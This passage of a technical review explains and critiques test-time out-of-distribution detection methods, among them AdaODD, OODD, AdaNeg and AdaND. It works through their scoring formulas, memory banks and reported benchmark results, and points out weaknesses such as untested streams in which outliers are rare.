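Here *f*(*x*) is the list of raw outputs for input *x*, one per class, *P* is the running average, and *M* is the number of suspected outliers so far. The final score is

> score(*x*) = Σ exp *f*_c(*x*) / (1 + *P*_c)

where the sum runs over the classes *c*. A class that outliers often resemble has a large *P*_c and so counts for less. These tend to be the common classes, which attract confident predictions for outliers.

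A wrong guess does less harm here than in AUTO. It shifts an average by one part in *M* + 1, and it can't affect the classifier's accuracy because the network doesn't change. The filter still has to be reasonably good. Miao and colleagues found that ordinary training left rare classes looking too much like outliers, so they changed the training loss to make the network's energy more even across classes. They report that with this change, adapting on the filter's guesses worked nearly as well as adapting on the true labels.

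*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, describes growing interest in methods like this one, which adapt during deployment without updating the model.

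## AdaODD: storing test features instead of changing the network

AdaODD, the method of Zhang and colleagues, never retrains the network. It stores the features of incoming inputs as separate entries in a bank and compares later inputs with them. AdaptOD also leaves the network unchanged, but it keeps only a single running average of its suspected outliers.

### What knowing the outliers is worth

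The argument for AdaODD starts with the two bell curves described earlier. When the OOD curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, lowering the cut-off from 1.96 to 1.35 raises the share of OOD inputs caught from 53% to 90%.

Lowering the cut-off from 1.96 to 1.35 makes the detector wrongly flag about another 6% of ID inputs, not the 4% that Zhang and colleagues report. They assume that it accepts 95% of ID inputs at 1.96, which is true only if it also flags everything below −1.96. The detector in the example flags only high values, so it accepts 97.5% of ID inputs at 1.96 and 91.2% at 1.35. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed outlier, the lower cut-off is better only when more than about 15% of inputs are OOD.

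The example also assumes that the designer has real outliers to learn from. In the accompanying simulation, Zhang and colleagues added known OOD samples to a bank of 5,000 ID samples, and even a few greatly reduced the number of missed outliers. A deployed detector has to rely on its own predictions to identify outliers. With the cut-off at 1.96 and an OOD share of 10%, about 30% of the inputs it flagged would be ID. None of the flagged inputs would lie between 1.35 and 1.96, where most of the missed outliers are.

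### How AdaODD scores and stores an input

The bank starts with the features of all the training images, each scaled to length one and given a weight of 1. For a new input with feature vector *z*, also scaled to length one, AdaODD finds the *k* nearest entries in the bank and computes

> score(*x*) = −(1/*k*) Σ *s*ᵢ ‖*z* − *z*ᵢ‖

where the sum runs over those entries, ‖*z* − *z*ᵢ‖ is the distance to entry *i* and *s*ᵢ is its weight. The threshold λ is a negative number that 95% of held-out ID inputs exceed. *k* is 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

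AdaODD then decides whether to store the input, using a margin γ of at least 1:

> score < γλ: store it as a suspected outlier, with weight κ
>
> score > λ/γ: store it as ID, with weight 1
>
> otherwise: do not store it

This κ is unrelated to AUTO's κ, which is the ID share. With λ = −0.6 and γ = 1.5, AdaODD stores inputs that score below −0.9 as outliers and those that score above −0.4 as ID. It flags an input that scores −0.7 but doesn't store it.

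For CIFAR-10, γ is 1.5 and κ is 5, although the paper swaps the two symbols in one sentence. For ImageNet, κ is 10 and γ is 1, which leaves no margin, so AdaODD stores every input it flags, including the 5% of ID inputs that fall below the threshold by design.

The ID entries probably contribute little. Zhang and colleagues expect only a marginal gain from them because the bank already holds the whole training set. When Balachandran tested an ID bank of this type in 2026, it scored 0.026 AUROC below its frozen baseline.

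### Why stored outliers need extra weight

Without the weight κ, storing an outlier would make the detector more likely to accept the next one as ID. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with *k* = 1, a threshold of −1 and a bank that contains the points [0, 0] and [1, 1]. An outlier at [2, 2] is 1.41 away from its nearest neighbour, so it scores −1.41 and the detector flags it. If the bank also stores an outlier at [2.5, 2.5], the nearest neighbour is only 0.71 away. With a weight of 1, the score rises to −0.71 and the detector accepts the point at [2, 2] as ID. With a weight of 5, the score is −3.54 and the detector flags the point again, as it would with any weight above 1.41.

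This example omits the step that scales each vector to length one. After scaling, [1, 1], [2, 2] and [2.5, 2.5] would be the same point, so the distances between them would be zero and changing the weight would have no effect.

The same thing could happen in practice if outliers are nearly identical. An input whose neighbours are all stored outliers still passes if its average distance to them is less than |λ|/κ. If a faulty camera keeps sending the same unfamiliar frame, each stored copy brings the next one's score closer to zero. A margin above 1 should stop this in time, because AdaODD stops storing the copies while it is still flagging them, but the ImageNet setting doesn't provide this protection.

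The weight also magnifies mistakes. If an ID input's 50 neighbours are all about equally far away, one wrongly stored neighbour with a weight of 5 moves the input's score 8% further from zero, and about a dozen such neighbours double the score.

A more obvious design compares an input's distance to known ID examples with its distance to outliers. Zhang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. FPR95 averaged 0.9% and AUROC was 0.998 when they supplied a tenth of the test outliers in advance, correctly labelled, but FPR95 was 99.8% and AUROC was 0.018 when the detector had to collect its own suspected outliers. They attribute the failure to wrong entries and to starting with no stored outliers. But random errors would push AUROC towards 0.5, and a value this close to zero means the ranking had reversed, as AUTO's did on corrupted images.

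### Results on streams made only of outliers

These are the main FPR95 results, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Known classes | Outliers | Frozen nearest-neighbour score | AdaODD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 24.53% | 2.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 25.29% | 5.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 25.55% | 4.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 27.57% | 15.82% |
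| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 50.90% | 7.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 30.77% | 7.24% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 59.00% | 4.48% |
| ImageNet | SUN (scenes) | 68.82% | 18.70% |
| ImageNet | Places | 76.28% | 33.59% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 11.77% | 7.13% |
| ImageNet | Average | 53.97% | 15.97% |

The 23.23% and 38% reductions claimed in the abstract are absolute differences in percentage points, and the first should be 23.53. In relative terms, AdaODD reduced the number of missed outliers by 76% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet.

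AdaODD helped much less when the outliers resembled the known classes. For a CIFAR-10 network, this time trained with a contrastive loss, it lowered FPR95 only from 38.83% to 34.73% when the outliers were CIFAR-100 images.

The streams behind the main results appear to contain no ID inputs. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on ID data first, then fed in the outliers one dataset at a time. Every suspected outlier in the bank was therefore a real one, which is the best case for a method that learns from the inputs it flags. They acknowledge the worry that a detector could do well on such a stream by treating every new input as an outlier, and they note elsewhere that outliers are usually scarce in practice.

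They also tested three other kinds of stream on CIFAR-10:

| Stream | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One outlier dataset, bank reset each time | 2.17% | 5.80% | 4.90% | 15.82% |
| All four in this order, same bank throughout | 2.17% | 5.37% | 2.10% | 3.83% |
| All four mixed together | 1.13% | 5.17% | 2.59% | 5.69% |
| One outlier dataset shuffled with ID images | 2.32% | 5.48% | 4.87% | 14.97% |

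Exposure to several kinds of outlier helped AdaODD, but mixing two kinds removed much of AUTO's benefit. One likely reason is that AdaODD's threshold is fixed, whereas AUTO's margin falls as it finds outliers. However, a bank with more heavily weighted entries can also lower the scores of ID inputs, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many ID inputs AdaODD flagged after these longer runs.

The shuffled stream is the most realistic, and the results on it are almost unchanged. But the paper doesn't give the stream's OOD share or the detector's false-alarm rate on it. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for this test on the CIFAR-10 training images, whose features tend to be closer together than those of new images. The detector may therefore have flagged more than 5% of the new ID images, which would make its FPR95 look better than it was.

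Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 images in the stream and found that AdaODD accepted about as many outliers as before, for example 2.17% of SVHN images at the highest noise level. They conclude that covariate shift has little effect. But this test also doesn't measure how many of the noisy CIFAR-10 images AdaODD wrongly flagged, and the number of accepted outliers would be just as low if it had flagged all of them.

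Zhang and colleagues also compared AdaODD with versions of older detectors that retrain the network on each suspected outlier. Retraining lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's average FPR95 over four datasets from 25.7% to 20.8% and took 24.9 milliseconds per image. AdaODD reached 7.2% in 5.8 milliseconds per image. The energy detector got slightly worse with retraining. They built these baselines themselves and trained them on one outlier at a time, so the comparison doesn't show how AdaODD compares with AUTO.

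### Measuring forgetting in a bank

A bank can make the detector start rejecting ID inputs from a class, even though it can't affect the classifier's ability to recognize that class. Zhang and colleagues measure this by running all the ID data through the detector again after adaptation and calculating the percentage it still accepts at the original threshold. This percentage, which they call ID re-evaluation accuracy, starts at 95% because they chose the threshold to produce that value.

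On ImageNet, they ran this test with several margins:

| Margin γ | ID inputs still accepted | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 93.2% | 15.97% |
| 1.1 | 94.4% | 30.16% |
| 1.2 | 94.6% | 37.81% |
| Nothing stored | 95.0% | 54.32% |

(The paper prints 93.10% for the first average, but its four results average 93.2%.) In the main ImageNet result, the false-alarm rate therefore rises from 5% to 6.8% by the end of the stream. That is about a third more false alarms but far fewer missed outliers, which is worthwhile if outliers are common. Even a slightly wider margin removes much of the benefit.

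The weight κ creates a similar trade-off. A larger κ always improved outlier detection and reduced the share of ID inputs accepted, although more than 93% were still accepted on ImageNet with κ = 10. Replacing the average in the score with only the *k*-th neighbour's weighted distance caught the most outliers on CIFAR-10, but the detector then usually accepted fewer than 90% of ID inputs. With the median, it accepted more ID inputs but caught fewer outliers.

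These tests measure how much real outliers crowd out the known classes. They barely test self-poisoning, because a stream made only of outliers contains no ID inputs for AdaODD to store as outliers. The result could be very different on an ordinary stream. At the start, the ImageNet detector flags 5% of ID inputs and 46% of outliers. If 1% of the stream were OOD, about 91% of the first suspected outliers would be ID images, and each would enter the bank with a weight of 10. Repeating the re-evaluation after a stream with few outliers would show how much damage these entries do.

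### A linear correction that stores no inputs

A detector can also learn from the stream without a bank or pseudo-labels. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced ETLT, which takes the scores of an existing detector and fits a linear regression that predicts them from the network's features. The regression's predictions then replace the original scores:

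> β = (*Z*ᵀ*Z*)⁺ *Z*ᵀ*S*
>
> new score(*x*) = *z*ᵀβ

Each row of *Z* is one input's feature vector, *S* lists the original scores, and ⁺ marks a generalized inverse.

This helps when the original detector makes isolated mistakes. Take four inputs with a single feature each (the numbers are invented):

| Input | Feature | Original score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OOD | 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
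| OOD | 2 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| ID | 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ID | 4 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The classifier was overconfident on the second input and gave it the highest score. A straight line can't reproduce that exception, so the input scores below both ID inputs.

The online version stores only two running sums, one of *Z*ᵀ*Z* and one of *Z*ᵀ*S*. For the 128 features of the CIFAR network, these sums are a 128 × 128 table and a list of 128 numbers, however long the stream gets. AdaODD's bank keeps growing because its algorithm has no step that removes entries.

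With about one OOD image for every five ID images, ETLT lowered the average FPR95 of MSP from 51.37% to 12.30% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.21% to 51.63% on CIFAR-100. The online version, working in batches of 32, reached 15.06% and 55.84%. But ODIN, a variant of MSP that slightly alters each image before scoring it, got worse on CIFAR-10, with AUROC falling from 0.910 to 0.861.

The successor to ETLT, by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses the same regression under the name RTL and adds a guarantee. It assumes that an ideal linear score ranks every ID input above every OOD input by a margin of at least *t*, and that the original detector's errors are independent, average zero and have a typical size of at most ν. The corrected scores then rank all the inputs correctly with probability at least 1 − δ if

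> *t*/ν > min{2√(2 log(*n*/δ)), 2√(2*r* log(2*r*/δ))}

where *n* is the number of inputs and *r* is the rank of the feature matrix, which can't exceed the number of features.

This guarantee is weaker than it seems. Whenever *t*/ν exceeds the first term, the uncorrected scores already rank everything correctly, by the same argument. The second term is smaller only when *r* is tiny, which means 1 or 2 for 12,000 inputs and δ = 0.05. Ordinary averaging explains the gains better, because fitting 128 coefficients to 12,000 inputs leaves only about 1% of the error variance if the errors are independent.

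Averaging doesn't remove errors that many similar inputs share. The *Appendix of Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) includes pictures of plants and scenes whose backgrounds resemble those of in-distribution images, and the correction wrongly raised their scores.

The appendix also has results for different OOD shares. These are the changes in AUROC when the original detector is MSP:

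| OOD share | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | +0.061 | +0.077 |
| 50% | +0.034 | +0.069 |
| 80% | +0.005 | +0.032 |
| 90% | −0.017 | −0.006 |

With MSP, the correction works best when outliers are fairly rare, which is where AUTO gained least. With energy on CIFAR-100, however, the correction slightly lowered AUROC when 10% of inputs were outliers and raised it by 0.039 when 50% were. In 2022, Fan and colleagues varied the OOD share from 5% to 95% and also found that the correction made detection worse when ID inputs were scarce.

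The correction also needs enough inputs. With far fewer inputs than the network's 128 features, the regression reproduces the original scores. With somewhat more, the correction can make detection worse. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the AUROC of MSP by 0.049 with 100 ID and 20 OOD images, and by 0.024 with 200 ID and 40 OOD images. It consistently raised the AUROC when there were at least 500 ID images.

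### What a frozen network protects

Neither AdaODD nor the linear correction can reduce the classifier's accuracy, whereas AUTO cost its ResNet-50 2.7 points on ImageNet.

A correct prediction is useful only if the detector accepts the image. If AdaODD wrongly flags a truck, the system sends the image to a reviewer or a fallback policy, even if the network confidently recognizes the truck. The classifier's accuracy on the known classes, the usual measure of forgetting, would not change even if the detector flagged every truck.

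An operator can catch this by running the ID re-evaluation on a reserve of known ID examples during deployment. If the detector starts to accept far fewer of them, the operator can delete recent entries from the bank and keep the rest, which is much harder to do with changes to a network's weights. The check won't reveal outliers that the detector wrongly accepts. It also won't show how the detector handles known objects whose appearance has changed since release, because the reserve contains only their old versions.

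## OODD and AdaNeg: growing a bank of suspected outliers

OODD and AdaNeg, unlike AdaODD, give their banks a fixed number of slots, so each needs a rule for which suspected outliers to keep. Both keep the most extreme ones, because an input that looks nothing like any known class is less likely to have been flagged by mistake.

### How OODD scores an input

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, leave the network frozen and compare each input's features with two banks, one of known ID features and one of suspected outliers. (This is a different group from the one behind AUTO.)

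OODD builds its ID bank before release and never changes it. It takes four random crops of each training image and keeps the one that the classifier is most confident about. It then keeps the most confident half of these crops in each class, so the bank should hold clear views of the objects rather than background. An input's ID score is its cosine similarity to the *K*-th most similar crop in the bank, where *K* is 5 for CIFAR-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet.

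The outlier bank is a priority queue, a list that always keeps its weakest entry, here the one with the highest ID score, at the front. When the queue is full, a new input replaces that entry only if its own ID score is lower. The queue has 128 slots for CIFAR-10, 512 for CIFAR-100 and 2,048 for ImageNet.

The final score combines the two banks:

> score(*x*) = cos(*z*, *K*-th most similar ID entry) − cos(*z*, fifth most similar outlier entry)

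where *z* is the input's feature vector. Suppose two inputs both have an ID score of 0.70, which the ID bank alone can't separate. If the fifth most similar outlier entry has a similarity of 0.40 to the first input and 0.75 to the second, their final scores are 0.30 and −0.05.

OODD works in batches of 512 and updates the queue before scoring each batch, so outliers that arrive in the same batch make each other easier to detect.

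An empty queue would make the first scores erratic, so OODD starts with artificial outliers. These are the crops of training images that the classifier is least confident about, whereas the ID bank holds the most confident ones. Some go into the queue, where real outliers can replace them. Others (5 for CIFAR, 128 for ImageNet) go into a small permanent store that OODD searches together with the queue.

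### Five inputs and a queue of three

In this example with invented numbers, a three-slot queue starts with artificial outliers at 0.70, 0.66 and 0.60, and inputs arrive one at a time.

| Input | Kind | ID score | Enters? | Queue afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | OOD | 0.55 | yes | crop 0.66, crop 0.60, OOD 0.55 |
| 2 | ID | 0.90 | no | crop 0.66, crop 0.60, OOD 0.55 |
| 3 | ID, a dark photo of a truck | 0.58 | yes | crop 0.60, ID 0.58, OOD 0.55 |
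| 4 | OOD | 0.62 | no | crop 0.60, ID 0.58, OOD 0.55 |
| 5 | OOD | 0.50 | yes | ID 0.58, OOD 0.55, OOD 0.50 |

The bank now holds the truck instead of input 4, a real outlier. The truck is at the front, so the next input that scores below 0.58 will replace it. If no such input comes, the truck stays permanently, because entries don't expire.

The score needed to enter the bank has dropped from 0.70 to 0.58, and like AUTO's margin, it can only fall. Input 4 would have been added if it had come first.

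One misjudged truck does little harm to later trucks, since the final score uses the fifth most similar outlier entry. Five would be a problem, but as the paper describes the method, they don't make a sixth more likely to be stored, because entry depends only on the ID score and the ID bank never changes. AdaODD instead decides what to store using a score computed from the bank itself, so one wrong entry can lead to another.

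### What the queue adds

Yang, Zhu and colleagues used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates "near" outliers, which resemble the known classes, from "far" ones. These are the average FPR95 values:

| Known classes | Outliers | Frozen nearest-neighbour score | Best other method | OODD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 34.01% | 33.80% | 36.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 24.27% | 24.27% | 17.44% |
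| CIFAR-100 | near | 61.22% | 55.07% | 56.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 53.65% | 50.74% | 24.74% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 60.18% | 54.51% | 53.70% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 27.27% | 27.20% | 20.89% |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 70.87% | 64.96% | 71.41% |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 34.13% | 24.67% | 27.63% |

The abstract's "26.0% improvement" is the difference in percentage points on far outliers for CIFAR-100, by far the largest gain in the table. On near outliers, OODD beats every other method only on ImageNet-200. One would expect this, because its queue collects the images with the lowest ID scores, which include unusual ID images as well as near outliers.

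The ablation on ImageNet-200 shows where the gain comes from:

| Parts in use | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.57% | 30.35% |
| Selected ID crops only | 58.92% | 26.97% |
| Queue only | 53.85% | 21.47% |
| Permanent artificial outliers only | 59.14% | 37.09% |
| All three | 53.70% | 20.89% |

The queue does nearly all the work. Artificial outliers on their own make far detection worse, so they are poor substitutes for real ones, and their main use is to steady the first few batches. Starting the queue with a few real outliers of the right kind lowered FPR95 on far outliers to 16.83%. (The "queue only" figures are identical to those that the paper's supplement gives for OODD without artificial outliers. If that version kept the selected crops, the row shows two parts working together.)

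OODD is also fast. It took 3.98 seconds to turn features into scores on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.61 for the usual nearest-neighbour search and 82.07 for RTL++, a version of the linear correction by Fan and colleagues. Part of the speedup comes from using cosine similarity. For vectors of length one, the Euclidean distance is √(2 − 2 cos), so both measures rank neighbours identically, but a graphics processor can compute all the cosines in one matrix multiplication.

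### The order in which outliers arrive

To test changing outliers, Yang, Zhu and colleagues ran three outlier datasets one after another past a CIFAR-100 network, in three different orders. Arranged by each dataset's place in the order, the FPR95 values are:

| Outliers | Without OODD | Came first | Came second | Came third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textures | 53.56% | 35.33% | 42.40% | 45.42% |
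| Places365 | 60.70% | 50.60% | 53.61% | 58.63% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 51.75% | 8.12% | 17.76% | 18.68% |

OODD always helped, but less on later datasets. On Places365, the gain shrank from 10 points to 2. The falling entry score probably explains this, since earlier outliers already fill the slots and only more extreme inputs can replace them. AdaODD, whose bank never runs out of space, did better on later datasets.

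An operator who expects outliers to change could let entries expire after a set time, but ID images would then fill the free slots whenever few outliers arrived.

### Words for things that are not in the picture

AdaNeg works with a vision-language model, usually CLIP. Such a model is trained on images and their captions, and it turns both into feature vectors in the same space. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat", so the designer needs a list of class names but no training images. An image counts as in-distribution if it belongs to a class on the list, regardless of what CLIP was trained on.

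A text-based classifier also makes it easy to describe what is *not* on the list. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, introduced NegLabel, which takes thousands of words from large text collections, chosen to be far in meaning from the known classes. These are its negative labels. The score is the share of probability that goes to the known classes:

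> *S*_text(*x*) = Σ over known labels of exp(cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σ over all labels of exp(cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ)/τ)

Here *v* is the image's feature vector, *c*ᵢ is the feature vector of label *i*, and τ is 0.01, which makes small differences in similarity count heavily. Take "dog" and "cat" as the known classes and "boat" and "plant" as negative labels (invented similarities):

| Image | dog | cat | boat | plant | Score |
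| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.997 |
| Sailing boat | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Brick wall | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The brick wall resembles none of the four words, so the score doesn't show whether it belongs to a known class. Using 10,000 negative labels makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. With ImageNet as the known classes, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 1.91% on photographs of plants and animals, but 43.56% on textures, which are hard to name.

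*AdaNeg* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) measures this misfit by how close the negative labels are to the known labels, relative to how close they are to the outliers' real labels. Lower values are better, and the average on the SUN scenes was 0.073 for NegLabel's words and 0.039 for the representations AdaNeg builds from test images.

### From cached images to proxies

AdaNeg gives every label, known or negative, a row with ten slots for image features. It first computes the text score of an incoming image and then applies this rule, with a threshold γ and a gap *g*, both 0.5:

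> *S*_text < γ − *g*γ = 0.25: store under the most similar negative label
>
> *S*_text ≥ γ + *g*(1 − γ) = 0.75: store under the most similar known label
>
> otherwise: do not store

If the row is full, the new image replaces the stored image with the least decisive text score, but only if its own score is more decisive. The brick wall that scored 0.50 isn't stored. But if a few other brick walls score below 0.25, AdaNeg stores them, and the next brick wall will closely resemble a stored image even though it doesn't resemble any of the words.

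To use the bank, AdaNeg combines each row's images with the label's text vector into one vector, called a proxy. The simpler version averages them. The version in the final method recalculates each proxy for every input and weights each entry by exp(−5.5 × (1 − similarity to the input)). An entry with a similarity of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.5. AdaNeg then calculates the score again with proxies in place of the text vectors and adds a tenth of it to the text score:

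> score(*x*) = *S*_text(*x*) + 0.1 × *S*_proxy(*x*)

Both parts lie between 0 and 1, so the bank can change the order of two inputs only if their text scores differ by less than 0.1. This limits the harm from a badly filled bank. The storage rule also limits it because, like OODD's rule, it doesn't depend on what the bank already contains. It uses only the text score.

These are the FPR95 results on ImageNet-1K, with those that Yang, Zhu and colleagues report for adding OODD's queue to NegLabel:

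| Outliers | NegLabel | NegLabel with OODD | AdaNeg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist | 1.91% | 0.85% | 0.59% |
| SUN | 20.53% | 12.94% | 9.50% |
| Places | 35.59% | 30.68% | 34.34% |
| Textures | 43.56% | 30.67% | 31.27% |
| Average | 25.40% | 18.79% | 18.92% |

The two banks do about equally well when paired with the same text score. With a weaker text score, adding a bank can make detection worse. MCM, which takes the maximum softmax probability over CLIP's known labels alone, had an AUROC of 0.898 on Places, and adding OODD's queue lowered it to 0.871.

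AdaNeg barely improved detection of near outliers on ImageNet, with FPR95 falling from 69.45% to 67.51%. AUROC can be misleading on its own. In a medical test with chest X-rays as the known class and CT scans as outliers, AdaNeg raised AUROC from 0.635 to 0.935, but FPR95 stayed at 100%. This means that a threshold accepting 95% of the X-rays would also accept every CT scan.

Zhang and Zhang found that more slots per label helped. Widening the gap improved detection of far outliers, while narrowing it helped with near outliers, which rarely get extreme text scores. The full bank for ImageNet takes 215 MB, and speed drops from 592 to 476 images per second.

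Shuffling the stream in three ways changed AUROC by less than 0.001. But AdaNeg started with an empty bank for each outlier dataset, so these shuffles don't test what happens when one kind of outlier follows another.

### When outliers are rare

The share of outliers mattered far more than their order. In a test of stream length with SUN outliers, 44% of the inputs were OOD, and the longest stream gave exactly the main SUN result, so the main test probably had the same share. Zhang and Zhang also varied the share, again with SUN:

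| OOD share | NegLabel | AdaNeg | AdaNeg with adaptive gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 22.42% | 21.00% | 20.50% |
| 91% | 21.11% | 12.49% | 12.22% |
| 50% | 20.99% | 9.81% | 9.73% |
| 9% | 20.92% | 15.61% | 12.98% |
| 1% | 21.48% | 20.71% | 15.61% |
| 0.1% | 23.69% | 26.28% | 18.43% |

When outliers make up 1% of the stream, the plain version loses almost all of its advantage, and at 0.1%, it is worse than the frozen baseline. Zhang and Zhang traced this to wrong entries in the bank. The 0.1% stream had 1.28 million ID images and 1,280 outliers. If 1% of the ID images had text scores below 0.25, at least ten of every eleven images stored as outliers would be ID. AdaNeg's replacement rule can't remove them from rows that never fill up, and the bank has 100,000 slots for outliers.

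The adaptive gap, which Zhang and Zhang call AdaGap, makes the storage rule stricter for whichever kind is rare. It estimates the ID share *r* from the detector's own verdicts on the last 10,000 inputs and changes the first condition to

> *S*_text < γ × (1 − max(*g*, *r*))

The limit is still 0.25 at *r* = 0.5 but falls to 0.005 at *r* = 0.99. At *r* = 1, AdaNeg stops storing outliers. With this change, AdaNeg did better than the frozen baseline at every share tested.

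Its weak point is the estimate of *r*. If the text score wrongly flags 5% of ID images, *r* can't rise above about 0.95 even when the stream has no outliers, and AdaNeg would keep storing every image that scores below 0.025. Zhang and Zhang didn't test a stream with no outliers, so it is unclear how much this would matter.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues didn't test one either, and they don't state the OOD share in their main experiments. Their one test with few outliers compared ways of starting the queue. They mixed 10,000 ImageNet-200 images with 100 outliers and tracked AUROC over the first ten batches, about half of the stream. AUROC swung most when the queue started empty and least when it started with the artificial outliers.

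If that test used the normal 2,048 slots, real outliers could never have filled more than 5% of the queue, however good the filter was. Yang, Zhu and colleagues report that detection gets worse when the queue is very large, because ID images accumulate in it. But the size at which this happens depends on how many outliers arrive, so a queue that suits a half-OOD stream may be far too large for a stream with few outliers. If fewer outliers arrive than the queue has slots, ID images or leftover artificial outliers fill the rest.

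OODD's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this case. It assumes that the fraction of real outliers in the bank exceeds a threshold that depends on two constants the paper doesn't specify.

*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CoEvo, a successor to the negative-label methods that also replaces their fixed words. CoEvo keeps one bank of text and one of images, and uses the test images to find new negative labels. The paper reports a 45.98% reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet-1K compared with strong negative-label methods. This must be a relative reduction, because NegLabel's average FPR95 was only 25.4%. Evolving labels should fit unusual outliers better, but if they help decide which images to store, a wrong entry could lead to more wrong entries. AdaNeg prevents this by using a fixed text score.

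### What outliers do to an adapted classifier

OODD and AdaNeg leave the vision-language model unchanged. In *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the model changes. They ran three adaptation methods on CLIP: Tent, SoTTA (which trains only on the most confident inputs it has saved) and TPT (which adjusts the text prompt for each input and then resets it). An MCM filter removed suspected outliers before each update.

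They also ran each method with a perfect filter and with no filter to find out how much the filter's mistakes matter. The table gives the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of ID inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly, and the share of outliers that it flags. The known classes come from CIFAR-10, and frozen CLIP scores 86.47%.

| Method | Perfect filter | MCM filter | No filter |
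| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tent | 89.34% | 77.78% | 69.41% |
| SoTTA | 89.71% | 86.88% | 85.50% |
| TPT | 88.20% | 85.72% | 80.92% |

All three methods beat frozen CLIP when only ID inputs reach the update. With a realistic filter, only SoTTA still does, and only just.

On CIFAR-10, Tent with the MCM filter flagged 70.19% of outliers on average, compared with 91.07% for frozen CLIP, while ID accuracy rose from 82.64% to 88.69%. Some of that rise may come from accepting more inputs of every kind, since a flagged ID image counts as an error. On ImageNet with iNaturalist outliers, ID accuracy fell from 54.01% to 48.56%, and the share of outliers flagged fell from 86.53% to 35.74%.

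Cao and colleagues explain the decline through gradients, which determine how far each input moves the weights. Outliers often produced gradients ten times as large as those from ID inputs, so a few mistakes can outweigh many correct examples. With Tent on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, this self-poisoning through the network's weights had three stages. At first, the filter let only a few outliers through. Training on those raised the confidence of outliers in general, so the filter missed more of them. By the end, the model had fitted the outliers so well that their gradients shrank, and it could hardly tell them from ID inputs.

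### A separate detector with a frozen teacher

Cao and colleagues therefore freeze all of CLIP and train a separate detector, AdaND, a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image features. CLIP gives each input a pseudo-label, ID or OOD, and AdaND learns to predict these labels, updating after every 128 inputs. The method outputs CLIP's decisions for the first ten updates and AdaND's after that. Because CLIP never changes, AdaND's errors can't corrupt the pseudo-labels it later trains on.

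AdaND can do better than CLIP, the model that labels its training data, probably because a linear layer smooths out isolated mistakes, as the linear correction does. The layer would still learn any mistake that CLIP makes consistently.

On ImageNet, AdaND raised the harmonic mean from 64.77% to 73.09%. ID accuracy rose from 53.38% to 62.24%. Because the classifier was frozen, this gain came entirely from wrongly flagging fewer ID images. On the same four outlier datasets, AdaND's average FPR95 was better than AdaNeg's (16.00% against 18.92%), but its AUROC was worse (0.956 against 0.967). AdaND took 0.127 seconds per image, compared with 0.113 for frozen CLIP.

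Unlike the OODD and AdaNeg papers, this one includes a stream with no outliers. The danger there comes from the threshold, which AdaND sets by splitting the last 512 scores into the two most compact groups. The procedure always finds two groups, even if every input is ID. Cao and colleagues solve this by inserting an image of pure random noise after every eight inputs, which gives the threshold a real second group. These are the results on ImageNet:

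| System | ID accuracy, no outliers | Harmonic mean, with outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen CLIP | 47.68% | 64.77% |
| Frozen CLIP with noise images | 50.07% | 64.95% |
| AdaND without noise images | 37.54% | 73.00% |
| AdaND with noise images | 63.96% | 73.09% |

Without the noise images, AdaND would be the worst choice on a clean stream and nearly the best on a mixed one. An evaluation on mixed streams alone would have missed the weakness on clean ones. Cao and colleagues also tested outlier shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, but nothing between zero and 25%. Noise images are a safeguard in that range too and take little compute, but they look so unlike photographs that the detector can't learn much from them about subtle outliers.

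A 2026 successor, DDE, does not train a detector during deployment. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it in *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs*, argue that such training leads to overconfident errors and slow processing. DDE instead fits two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions for each class, one for inputs that belong to it and one for inputs that don't, and scores an input by comparing the two. The complaint about speed hardly applies to AdaND, which was only 13% slower than frozen CLIP. Their claim that DDE works well with little data is more interesting, because the other methods struggle when outliers are rare.

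### Adjusting one distribution instead of keeping a bank

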